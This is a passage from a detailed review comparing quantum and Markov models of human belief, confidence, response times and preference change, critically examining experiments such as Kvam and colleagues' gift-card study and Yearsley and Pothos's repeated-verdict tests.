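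The same mechanism causes that model's worst error. On 12% of trials, people switched from one end of the scale to the other. The Markov model with drift variability predicts only 2%. Its drift stays the same throughout a trial, so a drift that carries someone to the low end also keeps them there. The quantum model predicts 7%, which is still too low but closer.

These switches account for the quantum model's success at 2% coherence. In a rough calculation from the averaged percentages and about 860 trials, the two rows for switches favour the quantum model by around 260 points of G², while the other seven rows together favour the Markov model with drift variability by around 150.

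The switches were probably not aiming errors. When the researchers asked participants to hit a particular number on the scale, as they did regularly, participants missed by far less than the width of a group. Participants also switched toward the correct direction more often than away from it. At 2% coherence, those who began with a low rating, meaning they were confident in the wrong direction, switched to a high one 24% of the time, while those who began high switched to low 13% of the time. At 16% coherence, the figures were about 33% and 3%.

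A person with a definite belief could change their mind this abruptly if support sometimes jumped several levels at once, or if the drift changed during a trial. The Markov models in this comparison allowed neither. Their failure to predict switches is therefore evidence against small steps and a constant drift, but only indirect evidence against definite beliefs.

With stronger evidence, the quantum model has a different problem, which is that it predicts too few trials with two high ratings. At 8% coherence, half of all trials had two high ratings. The Markov model with drift variability predicts 49%, and the quantum model predicts 36%. In their review, Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that belief may change in a more classical way when decisions are easy, because an answer then removes little amplitude. That would explain why interference fades, but not why the quantum model's prediction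 is too low.

### Was the comparison fair?

Some features of the analysis favoured the quantum model. For the fitted conditions, the researchers reported BIC differences of 219, 36, −98 and −67, which include a penalty of about 108 points on the Markov model for having one extra parameter for each of the 11 participants. The quantum model comes out ahead at both of the lower coherence levels, but at 4% only because of this penalty. Without it, the difference there is −72, as in the earlier table, which means the Markov model fitted the data better.

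The penalty may also be too large. The researchers calculated it from 1,735 observations per person. But the number of blocks they describe implies only about 156 trials per person in the two fitted conditions at each coherence level, or about 1,716 for all 11 people. If 1,735 was the total, the penalty should be 82, and the quantum model's lead at 4% coherence falls from 36 to about 10. If we score each person separately, the penalty is about 56 and the Markov model leads by 17.

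The result also depends on the distribution chosen for the drift. The May 2019 draft used the coin-toss distribution, in which the average drift determines the spread. This gave the Markov model two parameters, the same number as the quantum model. The differences in the new condition were 198, 165, −26 and −130, so the quantum model led at 2% and 4% coherence and trailed at the other two levels, as it did with the normal distribution. Switching to the normal distribution reduced its lead by 124 points at 2% and by 135 at 4%. Both reductions are larger than the leads that remained, and another reasonable choice of distribution might eliminate those leads.

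The quantum model was also at a disadvantage because the researchers did not let its drift vary, even though the dots varied regardless of which model is correct. A quantum model with drift variability would average over waves that move at different speeds, which might correct its prediction at 8% coherence. The averaging would also weaken the interference, much as decoherence does. The results at 8% and 16% show that drift variability matters, but until someone fits this quantum model to the same data, they can't show that a Markov process describes easy decisions better than a quantum one.

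Grouping the ratings only discards detail in a Markov model, such as a change from 70 to 95, but in the quantum model it also adds an assumption about the mind. The analysis assumes that after someone answers 70, their state is still spread over the whole top third of the scale. If answering 70 instead narrows the state to that one level, the wave then evolves differently, and the model predicts different second ratings even after they are grouped. The comparison therefore tested one version of collapse, and a version in which people settle on an exact number could have done better or worse.

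The test was also easier for both models because the researchers estimated new parameters at every coherence level. It therefore did not show whether either model could explain how stronger evidence changes belief. A harder generalization test would be to fit the models at 2, 4 and 16% coherence and predict the ratings at 8%.

Later papers sometimes leave out the results less favourable to the quantum model. In their 2020 paper on open-system models, Busemeyer and colleagues cite the experiment as "further support for the quantum walk" without mentioning drift variability. Busemeyer and Wang write that the quantum model predicted most participants better, which is true only against the basic Markov model, except at 16% coherence. The original paper more cautiously concludes that neither process alone is sufficient for all conditions and participants. It proposes an open-system model and conjectures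 that the speed of decoherence depends on the strength of the evidence.

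## Which model predicts when people decide?

In the dot-motion experiments on confidence, a signal told people when to answer. Outside the laboratory, people mostly decide when they are ready, and Markov models have explained decision times better than any other measure. To predict them, the quantum walk needs an extra assumption about stopping, because it has no current level of evidence to compare with a boundary.

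### Checking for a decision

Busemeyer and colleagues proposed a quantum model of when people decide in 2006. They assumed that a person checks at short, regular intervals whether they have made up their mind. Each check is a measurement with three possible results. Levels near the top of the scale count as a decision for "right", levels near the bottom as a decision for "left", and those in between as no decision yet. If there is no decision, the state collapses to the levels in between and evolves from there until the next check.

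Suppose the checks are τ seconds apart, M_R is the matrix that keeps only the levels for "right", and M_N keeps only the undecided ones. The probability of choosing "right" at check number n is then

‖M_R U(τ) [M_N U(τ)]ⁿ⁻¹ ψ(0)‖²

The decision time is n times τ, and the modeller adds non-decision time as usual. In the 2006 model the checks were 10 milliseconds apart. The paper describes them as conscious observations, but people are unlikely to make a hundred of those a second, so the checks are easier to think of as an automatic process.

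The interval between checks matters because checking too often would keep the person from deciding. In the two-level example of the quantum walk, suppose level 1 means "undecided" and level 2 means "decided". After three intervals without any checks, the whole wave has moved to level 2, so a single check at that point is certain to find a decision. If the person makes three evenly spaced checks over the same period, the chance that one of them finds a decision is 58%. With nine checks it is 24%, and with ninety it is 3%.

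Over a very short time, the amplitude that reaches level 2 is proportional to the time, so the chance of finding the state there, which is the amplitude's squared size, is proportional to the time squared. Halving the interval between checks makes each check about a quarter as likely to succeed but only doubles the number of checks, so the overall chance roughly halves. In a Markov model, the chance of moving is proportional to the time itself, so halving the interval leaves the overall chance about the same. Physicists call the freezing caused by frequent checks the quantum Zeno effect, and psychologists have looked for a similar slowing when people make repeated judgments. In a quantum model of response times, the interval between checks is therefore a real assumption about the mind, and changing it changes the predictions even if drift and diffusion stay the same.

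### Why response times could have several peaks

The quantum model's most distinctive prediction about response times comes from the wave also moving back and forth. Suppose there are three levels and no drift, the person starts at level 1, and only level 3 counts as a decision. The first row below gives the percentage of trials on which the decision comes at each check when σ times the interval between checks is about 42 degrees. The second row is for a Markov model with equal rates up and down, set so that both models give the same percentage at the first check.

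| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum (%) | 6 | 32 | 27 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Markov (%) | 6 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Much of the quantum wave reaches level 3 by the second and third checks. The part that is still undecided then moves back towards level 1, so almost none of it is at level 3 at the fifth check. A second peak follows when the wave returns. The Markov percentages rise once and then fall.

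A second peak in people's response times would therefore be interesting, but it would not show which model is right. Busemeyer and colleagues note that real distributions often have bumps, which researchers usually treat as chance variation and smooth away. They add that other psychologists have explained multiple peaks by decisions made in several stages, or by people switching between strategies. Both explanations are compatible with people having definite beliefs.

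### The first comparison favoured the Markov model

Busemeyer and colleagues fitted both models to data from a signal-detection study that Ratcliff and Smith published in 2004. The instructions emphasized speed in one condition and accuracy in the other. For each condition, the models had to reproduce the proportion of errors and, separately for correct answers and errors, five percentiles of response time, from the 10th to the 90th. Each model had three adjustable parameters per condition: drift, diffusion and non-decision time.

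The Markov model fitted better in both conditions. Its chi-square misfit (lower is better) was 0.05 under speed instructions and 0.04 under accuracy instructions. The paper gives 0.1074 for the quantum model in both. One of these identical figures may be a misprint, because the quantum model matched the error rate almost perfectly under speed instructions but badly under accuracy instructions.

The results for the accuracy condition show where the quantum model went wrong:

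| | Observed | Markov | Quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 5.1% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| Median time, correct answers | 0.50 s | 0.51 s | 0.48 s |
| Median time, errors | 0.54 s | 0.51 s | 0.45 s |

People's errors were slower than their correct answers. The basic Markov model predicts no difference, an old problem that researchers solved by adding drift variability. Busemeyer and colleagues show in simulations that the quantum model can produce either fast or slow errors without this variability. But with the parameters that best fit these data, the quantum model's median error was faster than its median correct answer in both conditions, the opposite of what people did.

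The Markov parameters also make psychological sense, even though the model was refitted for each condition. The boundaries were not fitted, but lowering the noise has the same effect as moving them farther away. If we rescale the model so that the noise is equal in both conditions, the boundaries are 58% farther away under accuracy instructions, while the drift is only 15% lower. So in the model, the slower, more accurate answers come mostly from greater caution, which the instructions were meant to produce.

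Busemeyer and colleagues treated this as a first attempt with the simplest possible quantum model, and acknowledged that neither model included variation in non-decision time or the other parameters. Adding that variation might have helped the quantum model. It would probably have helped the Markov model too, because variation in drift would have let that model produce the slow errors it missed.

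### Adding noise to the wave

The pure quantum walk can give very jagged response-time distributions, unlike those usually found in experiments. Fuss and Navarro (2008), in *Response Time Distributions in Partially-Coherent Quantum Walk Models for Simple Decision Tasks*, showed that a little noise removes the jaggedness. Their walk moves in discrete steps, and each level has two amplitudes, one moving left and one moving right. At every step, noise partly destroys the coherence between them. A parameter sets the amount of noise, from 0 for a pure quantum walk to 1 for an ordinary random walk.

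In the simulations, the boundaries were 100 levels apart and the walk began midway between them. A noise level of 0.01 was enough to smooth out the jagged pattern but left a small second peak, which disappeared at 0.1. A smooth distribution with one peak is therefore evidence only against quantum models with almost no noise.

Fuss and Navarro found that the noisy quantum walks still reached a decision much sooner than the classical walk, even at a noise level of 0.9. An unbiased random walk needs 2,500 steps on average to get from the middle to a boundary 50 levels away, because its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time. The front of a quantum walk moves at a steady speed and reaches that boundary after about 71 steps.

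In their 2020 review, Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that such speed might be a reason for people to decide in a quantum way. But a classical walk also moves steadily if the evidence favours one side. With 60% of steps to the right, it would cover the 50 levels in about 250 steps. Also, a step has no fixed length in seconds, so a model that needs fewer steps does not necessarily predict faster decisions. If each step stood for one independent glimpse of the dots, then by Wald's result no procedure could reach the same accuracy with fewer glimpses on average.

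The noise in these simulations also turned left-moving amplitude into right-moving amplitude. The walk therefore hardly ever ended at the left boundary, and Fuss and Navarro found error rates near zero at most noise levels, so they thought the model needed refinement. This one-way conversion may also account for some of the model's speed.

Noisy quantum walks and classical walks can produce similar distributions, so it helps to know how well each can reproduce the other's results. Malaiya (2024), in *Examining the Model Fit of Quantum Random Walk Model*, used a Markov model to simulate response times on reasoning problems, which can take people tens of seconds, and then fitted a quantum walk to the simulated times. If a quantum walk can reproduce times generated by a Markov process, its good fit to real response times is weak evidence that people use a quantum process.

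### Many accumulators working at once

Navarro and Fuss (2013), in *What are the mechanics of quantum cognition?*, argue that quantum models make most sense as descriptions of a mental process, not as accounts of how people ought to reason. But they find it hard to tell what mental process would behave like a quantum walk, because the mathematics does not define what interference corresponds to in the mind.

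*Open parallel cooperative and competitive decision processes* (2013) offers an answer for one class of models. In its account, a person has a huge number of accumulators that gather evidence in parallel, instead of a single running total. Each accumulator follows its own path up and down the scale and has a phase that turns by 90 degrees every time the path changes direction. Accumulators with the same phase reinforce each other, and those with opposite phases cancel.

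A small example has eight accumulators, one for each possible path of three steps, all initially heading right. Three finish one level to the right of the start, three finish one level to the left, one finishes three levels to the right, and one finishes three levels to the left. If we simply count them, the chances of ending one level to the right and one level to the left are both 3/8.

Phases change the result. Of the three accumulators one level to the right, two arrived by a step to the right, and both had changed direction twice. They have the same phase and reinforce each other, so the chance of ending there rises to 5/8. Of the three accumulators one level to the left, two arrived by a step to the left, one after a single change of direction and the other after three. They have opposite phases and cancel, so the chance of ending there falls to 1/8. The sums are exactly those of a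 quantum walk, but every accumulator is always at a definite level, and the uncertainty lies in how the accumulators combine.

Shankar (2014), in *Quantum Random Walks and Decision Making*, doubts that neurons could implement a quantum random walk. Two accumulators would have to cooperate while they follow the same path and stop cooperating as soon as one turns. Ordinary connections between neurons cannot change that quickly and precisely. Shankar sketches a network that could do this, with four output neurons tracking each accumulator's phase, but its wiring would have to be extremely finely tuned. The model also has no mechanism for producing a particular answer on a given trial.

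Shankar also objects that the version Fuss and Navarro used is less accurate than people are on easy tasks. Only its starting state could favour one answer over the other, and even the most favourable start gave only 85% correct answers. Shankar shows that unequal starting amplitudes for left and right remove this limit. However, the starting state still represents the quality of the evidence, when it ought to describe the person before they have seen any evidence.

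Fuss and Navarro also combined this walk with noise and fitted it to response times from a perceptual decision experiment. According to the 2020 review by Busemeyer and colleagues, it did better than "a simple diffusion model". Epping and colleagues describe the advantage as small. The standard diffusion model lets the drift, the starting point and the non-decision time vary between trials, but a simple one normally does not. The result therefore does not show that the quantum walk would beat the version that diffusion researchers actually use.

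### Quantum particles in the evidence

*A Novel Quantum Approach to the Dynamics of Decision Making* (Rosendahl, Bizyaeva and Cohen, 2020) applies quantum theory to the evidence instead of to the person's level of support. In this model, the stimulus emits pieces of information that behave like quantum particles. The person detects each one as evidence for the first answer, as evidence for the second, or not at all. The detections add up in an ordinary Markov chain, which stops at a boundary, so the person's support always has a definite level.

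Rosendahl and colleagues did not fit the model to data. The model predicts a distribution of response times with ripples that fade as decisions get longer. The ripples arise partly because time in the model advances in whole steps, which is another reason not to read an uneven distribution as a sign that beliefs are in superposition.

### Choosing between gift cards

Epping and colleagues tested their open-system model on choices between pairs of restaurant gift cards. The cards differed in value, the restaurant's rating and prices, and its distance from home. Sixty-three people took part online, and the researchers excluded three who had given extreme preference ratings on more than 80% of trials. The other 60 each saw 49 pairs and chose at their own pace. The researchers also left out choices that took longer than 20 seconds.

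All three models had 21 levels of preference, and the person decided when a check found the preference at either end. The checks came at random times, at an average rate the researchers estimated for each person. Random timing gives a smooth distribution of response times, whereas checks at fixed intervals allow only certain exact times. The Markov model used the same checks, though it does not need them. In the equations as published, preference can reach an end level and move away again before the next check, so this is not quite the usual Markov model with absorbing boundaries. The Markov model's drift also varied only with how attractive the pairs were.

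The table shows the average fit per person. The last two columns add the AIC and BIC penalties for 49 choices.

| Model | Parameters | Mean G² | With AIC penalty | With BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | 4 | 222.69 | 230.69 | 238.26 |
| Quantum | 4 | 238.23 | 246.23 | 253.80 |
| Open system | 6 | 217.82 | 229.82 | 241.17 |

The purely quantum model did worst. The open-system model fitted significantly better for all 60 people, but this is little evidence for a quantum component, because the Markov model alone beat the quantum model by about 15 points, compared with 20 for the open-system model.

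Its advantage over the Markov model is more important and harder to judge. Epping and colleagues compared the average difference in G², 4.87, with the usual threshold for two extra parameters, 5.99. They concluded that on average there was not enough evidence to reject the Markov model. But this treats the average as if it came from one person, when 60 people contributed to it.

A pooled test would add up the differences, which gives about 292 points for 120 extra parameters. The threshold for 120 parameters is about 147, so the Markov model would clearly fail. The open-system model was also significantly better for 16 people individually, when chance alone should produce about three.

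BIC leads to a different conclusion. Its penalty for two extra parameters is 7.8 points per person, more than the average gain of 4.87, so it favours the Markov model by about three points. It also favours the Markov model for at least 44 of the 60 people, because their gains were below 5.99. With the lighter AIC penalty, the open-system model leads by less than one point. These results are consistent if the Markov model is missing something that is, for most people, too small to justify two more parameters. An effect that small would be hard to detect with only 49 choices per person.

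The chi-square thresholds are also only approximate. A mixing weight at the edge of its range tends to make the test too strict, but the quantum drift, which has no effect there, tends to make it too lenient. It is therefore hard to say how many of the 16 results would remain significant with accurate thresholds. The researchers could check by simulating data from each person's fitted Markov model and measuring how much the open-system model improves the fit by chance.

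The published equation also takes its jump rates from every entry of the intensity matrix, including the problematic negative ones. Epping and colleagues do not discuss whether this affected their fits.

Most of the estimated mixing weights were close to 0.9, which suggests a mainly Markov process. Epping and colleagues warn that this may be partly an artefact. Their fitting program started its search at the best Markov solution, where the weight is 1, and may have stopped at the first good solution nearby. Two people had weights between 0.2 and 0.3, so better solutions may exist far from the starting point for other people too. If so, the weights are too high, and the open-system model could fit better than the table shows. Starting the search from several places, including the best quantum solution, would test this.

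### Choice, time and confidence together

The quantum walk's stopping rule allows confidence to vary when people answer in their own time, an advantage that none of these comparisons measured. In the simplest Markov model, a person who answers in their own time always stops at the same level of support, so they should always be equally confident. To explain why confidence varies, modellers have to add a feature such as a boundary that changes between trials or evidence that keeps accumulating after the choice.

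In the 2006 quantum model, a decision only narrows the state to a range of levels. If levels 21 to 30 count as a decision for "right", a confidence rating given straight afterwards can fall anywhere in that range. The same principle explains ratings both when people answer on a signal and when they choose their own time. In the 2022 models, only the single level at each end counted as a decision, so they lacked this advantage.

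Epping and colleagues had the data for a broader test. After each choice, the gift cards stayed on the screen for 3 to 45 seconds, and participants then rated how strongly they preferred one to the other. The researchers left these ratings out of the 2022 analysis but planned to fit them together with choices and response times, and they expected the open-system model to fit best. The same parameters would then have to explain both when a person decides and how their preference changes afterwards, so the quantum part would be less able to compensate for something missing from the Markov model.

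## Do preferences swing back and forth while people think?

Someone comparing two restaurant gift cards may think about the money, then the distance, then the reviews. In the standard Markov model, these shifts of attention average out over many trials, so mean preference strength rises to a plateau whether or not the person made a choice earlier. In the quantum model, mean preference strength swings back and forth, and making a choice changes the later swings.

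In simulations reviewed by Busemeyer and colleagues, making a choice reduces the later swings in preference, so preferences are weaker than they would be without a choice at some delays (suppression) and stronger at others (bolstering). In the dot-motion experiment on choice and confidence, people gave their ratings at most 1.5 seconds after choosing, and these ratings were less extreme than when they made no choice, which resembles suppression. Busemeyer and colleagues therefore predict that bolstering would appear if people gave their ratings later.

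### Gift cards and gambles

In 2021, Kvam and colleagues reported two experiments with much longer delays. In the gift-card experiment, they analysed ratings from 105 students, after excluding 13 who had repeatedly picked a card that was worse in every respect. Each student saw 48 pairs of cards. After five seconds, a beep told one group to choose a card and another group to click a button specified beforehand. After another 3, 6, 9, 18, 30 or 45 seconds, the students rated their preference on a scale that went up to 30 in each direction.

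After nine seconds, preferences were 1.25 points weaker in the group that had chosen (95% interval 0.00 to 2.44). After 18 seconds, they were 1.70 points stronger (0.48 to 2.94).

In the gamble experiment, 62 participants compared pairs of bets such as a 40% chance of 600 points. Each participant first chose a bet in some blocks of trials and only clicked in others. They made this first response after four to six seconds, then rated their preference at a random time over the next 50 seconds or so. Preferences were weaker after a choice than after a click at about 4 to 9 seconds and 24 to 31 seconds, and stronger at about 16 to 22 seconds and 34 to 37 seconds.

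To find these periods, the researchers used Gaussian process regression, which estimates a smooth curve without fixing its shape in advance. The table gives the size of the effects on those curves.

| | Gift cards (scale of 0 to 30) | Gambles (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference between choosing and clicking | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| Highest minus lowest mean strength, after a click | 5.28 | 0.56 |
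| Highest minus lowest mean strength, after a choice | 3.50 | 1.07 |

Researchers often divide such differences by the standard deviation of the ratings to get an effect size, d. Kvam and colleagues give d = 0.44 for the largest difference with gift cards and 0.13 with gambles. The 0.44 seems to be a mistake, because the difference of 2.80 divided by their standard deviation of 8.62 is 0.32. The 0.13 is below the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call a small effect.

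### How good is the evidence for swings?

The best evidence for swings is that suppression came before bolstering in both experiments, even though the experiments differed in participants, options and design. An ordinary Markov model predicts neither effect. The statistical evidence for repeated swings is weaker.

Kvam and colleagues fitted a fifth-order polynomial to the average ratings and treated non-zero cubic, quartic and quintic terms as signs of oscillation. Such a polynomial has six coefficients, so it passes exactly through any six averages, and there were only six delays in the gift-card experiment. A curve that never falls can also need the higher terms. Suppose mean strength after t seconds is

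17 − 5 × exp(−t/5)

This curve climbs from 14.3 at three seconds to almost 17 and stays there. Yet the polynomial through its values at the six delays has a quintic coefficient of about 40 on the paper's standardized scale. The students' coefficients were −37 after a click and −29 after a choice. The opposite sign means their averages did not follow this particular curve, but a large quintic term alone does not show that preferences swung.

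The Gaussian process avoids this problem, but it can only estimate what happened between the delays. It places the period of bolstering at about 18 to 28 seconds, and the only ratings from that period came at 18 seconds, where the difference was 1.70 points (d = 0.20). The larger figure of 2.80 therefore seems to come from a part of the curve with no data. The later delays were also 9, 12 and 15 seconds apart, so the experiment could not show how many swings took place.

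The intervals may also be too narrow. The interval at 18 seconds is about as wide as we would expect if each of the roughly 840 ratings at that delay had come from a different person, but each student gave about eight of them. Some people habitually use the ends of a scale, and different students took part in the two conditions, so these habits could affect the difference between conditions. They would shift it in the same direction at every delay, so they can't explain why it reversed. But they make the difference at any one delay less certain, and the interval at nine seconds already touches zero.

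The gamble experiment avoids this weakness because everyone took part in both conditions, but its effects are tiny. Grouping the ratings into six-second periods gives about 620 ratings per condition in each of the eight periods. If these ratings were independent and choosing had no effect, there would still be about a one in five chance of a difference of 0.40 or more in at least one period. The true probability could be lower because differences between people partly cancel in this design.

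The gamble results also conflict with the claim that choosing dampens the swings, because the range of mean preference strength was almost twice as large after a choice as after a click. The two figures may have been swapped, since the polynomial terms point to slightly larger swings after a click. The range is also an imperfect measure because it includes the overall rise in preference strength during the trial. In the published results, only the gift-card experiment shows clear damping.

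Neither experiment paid people to report the strength of their preference accurately. In the gift-card experiment, a student could receive the card they had rated higher, however small the difference. In the gamble experiment, a stronger rating made it more likely that the person would play the gamble they preferred. A rating of 5 gave a 75% chance and a rating of 10 made it certain, so anyone with even a slight preference did best by answering 10. Average ratings were below 6, so most people evidently did not do this.

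### What the model fits add

Kvam and colleagues fitted Markov, quantum and open-system models to the average ratings. The Markov model predicted the same steady rise in both conditions, so it missed the main findings. The quantum model produced swings, suppression and bolstering, but missed the gradual strengthening of preferences in the gamble experiment. The open-system model reproduced all these patterns. It had the highest R² (the share of the variation that a model accounts for), even after adjusting for its additional parameters.

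This adjustment was lenient for the gift cards. The researchers fitted six parameters to 12 averages, one for each delay in each condition. Under the usual formula, the open-system model beats a three-parameter model if it removes more than three eighths of that model's squared error. In an ordinary regression, adding three useless parameters would remove about that much error by fitting noise, so the larger model would win nearly half the time. This leniency matters most for the comparison with the quantum model, since the Markov model cannot produce an effect of choice.

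The paper's text gives a mixing weight of 0.23 for gift cards, but its table of estimates gives 0.285. Both give 0.64 for gambles. Kvam and colleagues suggest that gift-card preferences were more quantum because they showed less of a steady rise. But the weight only scales the other parameters, and the Markov and quantum parts had separate diffusion rates. Multiplying each rate in the table by its weight gives 35 for the Markov part and 7.6 for the quantum part with gift cards, compared with 16 and 6.4 with gambles. By this measure, preferences were more Markov for gift cards than for gambles. The same calculation for the drifts gives almost the same balance in both experiments.

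There is also a problem with how the published equations handle time. The model assumes that people gradually lose interest in the options, so it converts the time of the rating, t₂, into a shorter effective time:

τ = t₂ × exp(−λ(t₂ − t₁))

Here t₁ is the time of the first response and λ is the rate at which people lose interest. With the fitted λ of 0.458 for gambles and a first response at five seconds, the effective time is 2.0 seconds for a rating made three seconds later, but only 0.15 seconds for one made ten seconds later. Waiting longer would thus return the person almost to where they began. The formula could be a misprint, and the researchers have shared their code, so others can check which formula they used.

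### Classical reasons for a rise and fall

Preferences might swing because people think about different attributes in turn. If most people consider the value of a gift card before they notice how far away the restaurant is, average preferences could strengthen and then weaken. Kvam and colleagues reply that attention switching doesn't predict how many swings will occur or when, or explain why different people's preferences should swing at the same time or why choosing should change the pattern.

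These are reasonable demands, but the quantum model meets only some of them. Its swings depend on the drift and diffusion, which the researchers estimated from the same averages the model was meant to explain. It also requires people's preferences to swing in step. If half the people had a 20-second cycle and the other half a 30-second cycle, their swings would cancel exactly at 30 seconds. The fitted models avoid this by giving everyone the same parameters. A classical model could make the same assumption, which might be better justified there if people read the attributes on the screen in a similar order.

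The effect of choosing is harder for attention models to explain, although attention may itself change after a decision. In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg et al. reanalyzed eye-tracking data and found that two predictions of a leading attention model failed. They proposed that some eye movements follow the decision instead of contributing to it. If choosing changes where people look, it could also change how their preferences develop.

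Another classical explanation is conflict between approach and avoidance. As a person moves towards choosing an option, its drawbacks matter more and the person backs away. The review by Busemeyer and colleagues includes a simulation of such a model, in which preferences oscillate without superposition. Like the quantum walk, the model predicts when the swings occur once its parameters are known, but it would need an added assumption about how making a choice affects preferences. Kvam and colleagues discuss this kind of model but did not fit one to their data, so their comparison left out the classical model most suited to producing swings.

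The theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957, explains the effect of choosing more directly. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when they think of the merits of an option they rejected, so they come to like the chosen one more (bolstering). In studies from 1964 and 1970, bolstering sometimes followed a period of suppression, which psychologists attributed to regret. Kvam and colleagues see these results as a precedent for their own, although the changes in those studies took up to an hour rather than a minute.

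Regret followed by dissonance would produce the observed order of suppression and then bolstering. It does not explain why preferences should also swing after a meaningless click, or why suppression should return later, as it did with gambles. But because regret and dissonance could also make choice affect later preference, such an effect is not specific evidence for a quantum process. *Does choice change preferences?* notes that several fundamental theories in psychology already hold that choosing can create or alter preferences.

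Preferences can also rise and fall around the moment of decision. Lee and Holyoak (2024) had people rate the value of both options while they were still deciding. The two values moved apart before people reported a choice, then partly returned toward their starting points. In the gift-card experiment, people who only clicked may have made up their minds later than those who had to choose at five seconds. Their preferences would then have peaked later, and the difference between the groups could have reversed over time. This would explain a single rise and fall, but not repeated swings.

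### Evidence from other studies

No direct replication of the 2021 experiments seems to have appeared by late 2026. Epping and colleagues left the preference ratings out of their response-time analysis, but those ratings came at the same six delays. Researchers could use them to test whether preferences swing back and forth, but not to test the effect of choosing, because everyone in that study made a choice.

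The closest independent test used eye movements, which let researchers follow one person through a whole decision without asking them anything. In *Ambivalence in decision making*, Rosner, Basieva and colleagues (2022) gave 45 students three dilemmas, such as whether a couple should keep a stray dog. The arguments for and against were on opposite sides of the screen. Students took about 15 seconds to decide but moved their gaze between the two sides about three times, fewer than the researchers had expected.

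Rosner and colleagues' open-system model has three states (yes, no and undecided) and predicts that any swings in attention will die down. By BIC, it described the eye movements better than two straight lines did in 98 of 135 first decisions, and in 104 of 135 when students reconsidered. Straight lines are a weak comparison, because almost any model that allows attention to change might fit better. Rosner and colleagues acknowledge that students may simply have read both sides and then gone back once to check. The results are consistent with an open-system model but do not favour it over a classical account of attention.

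*Quickest Detection for Human-Sensor Systems using Quantum Decision Theory* (2022) cites the 2021 result as evidence for the open-system model and uses that model to represent human decision-makers. But its method uses only the model's final state, after deliberation has ended, so it does not depend on whether preferences swing beforehand.

### From preferences to beliefs

Kvam and colleagues measured only the distance from the midpoint, so average preference strength could rise and fall without anyone changing which card they preferred.

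Beliefs about moving dots would allow a clearer test, because researchers can measure whether confidence in the correct direction falls or crosses the midpoint. In the experiment with two confidence ratings, average confidence did not fall, but people gave both ratings after at most 2.5 seconds of motion, which may be too early for a slow swing to appear.

The tasks also differ in whether new evidence keeps arriving. A gift card's details are all visible from the start, so later changes in preference must come from how the person thinks about them. Moving dots keep supplying new evidence, which could hide a swing in belief or stop it from developing. Researchers could separate the effects of thinking from those of new evidence by showing the dots briefly and then asking for confidence at delays of up to 45 seconds, with and without an earlier choice. Memory would fade during the delay, but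 fading alone should make confidence decline steadily instead of falling and then recovering.

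## Other tests on beliefs: repeated judgments, categories and probability estimates

Many beliefs change more slowly than those about moving dots. A juror's opinion, for example, can change as one piece of evidence follows another. If stating an opinion changes a person's mental state, stating it repeatedly should affect the final verdict. Quantum models predict that frequent judgments slow a change of opinion, which is another case of the quantum Zeno effect. Yearsley and Pothos (2016) looked for this effect in two experiments, reported in *Zeno's paradox in decision making*.

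### Twelve pieces of evidence

Participants read about Smith, who is accused of slipping sleeping pills into his flatmate's drink. The defence claims that the flatmate took an overdose deliberately. The first experiment recruited 450 people, and the second repeated it with 581. Most people at first judged Smith innocent (95% in the first and 89% in the second), and the researchers analysed only these people. Participants then read 12 weak pieces of prosecution evidence, such as an earlier conviction for assault. One group gave another verdict only at the end. Five other groups also gave verdicts along the way, after every one, two, three, four or six pieces.

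The researchers measured the "survival probability", the share of people who answered "innocent" every time. In an idealized quantum model with two levels, innocent and guilty, the evidence gradually turns the state from one towards the other. If all the evidence together turns it through an angle γ, and the person gives N evenly spaced verdicts, the survival probability is

cos²ᴺ(γ/N)

Each verdict of "innocent" returns the state to the innocent level, so the next piece of evidence turns it from there again. Many small turns with a verdict after each therefore move the state less than one large turn does, as also happens with frequent checks for a decision.

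Yearsley and Pothos also gave each verdict a small chance of being wrong. Their rival Bayesian model has the same error rate and responds to evidence in the same way when there are no intermediate verdicts, but in this model a verdict only reports the belief, without changing it. Each extra verdict therefore just adds another chance of error, so survival falls.

The table shows the predictions for an invented case in which every piece of evidence counts equally and γ is 45 degrees.

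| Verdicts after the first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum, no errors | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Quantum, 3% errors | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Bayesian, 3% errors | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

With errors, survival in the quantum model rises at first and then dips, because the slips eventually outweigh the slowing.

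The researchers set the parameters from the first verdict each group gave after seeing some evidence, for which the two models give the same predictions. In the first experiment, the estimated error rate was 3%, and the twelfth piece of evidence in a row counted about 30% as much as an equally strong first piece. They then predicted the survival probabilities without changing the parameters.

Survival in the first experiment generally rose with the number of verdicts and dipped at the highest number, as the quantum model predicted. Yearsley and Pothos (2016), in *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating*, report a Bayes factor of 340,000 to 1 in favour of that model. A second comparison, following the group with 12 verdicts from one verdict to the next, gave 8.2 billion to 1. The second experiment also favoured the quantum model, although survival first fell with one intermediate verdict.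 Yearsley and Pothos attribute this fall to a further assumption in their quantum model, that evidence regains its full weight after each verdict.

These Bayes factors are hard to take literally. They compare the quantum model with a single rival, which predicts falling survival on the assumption that people make errors independently at each verdict. The 12 data points in the second comparison are also not independent, because they come from the same 64 people and anyone who survives 12 verdicts has already survived the first 11.

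If verdicts only report beliefs, survival (the share of people who say "innocent" every time) cannot exceed the share who would say it at the end if asked only once. A rise in survival above that level is therefore evidence against every model in which answering doesn't change beliefs. But the first experiment had only 64 to 76 people in each group, so each share has a margin of error of up to about 12 percentage points.

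### Commitment as an explanation

Participants had to justify every verdict in writing and then saw a reminder of their answer on a screen. Someone who has just written down a reason to think Smith is innocent may want to stay consistent, or may anchor on that opinion and adjust it too little.

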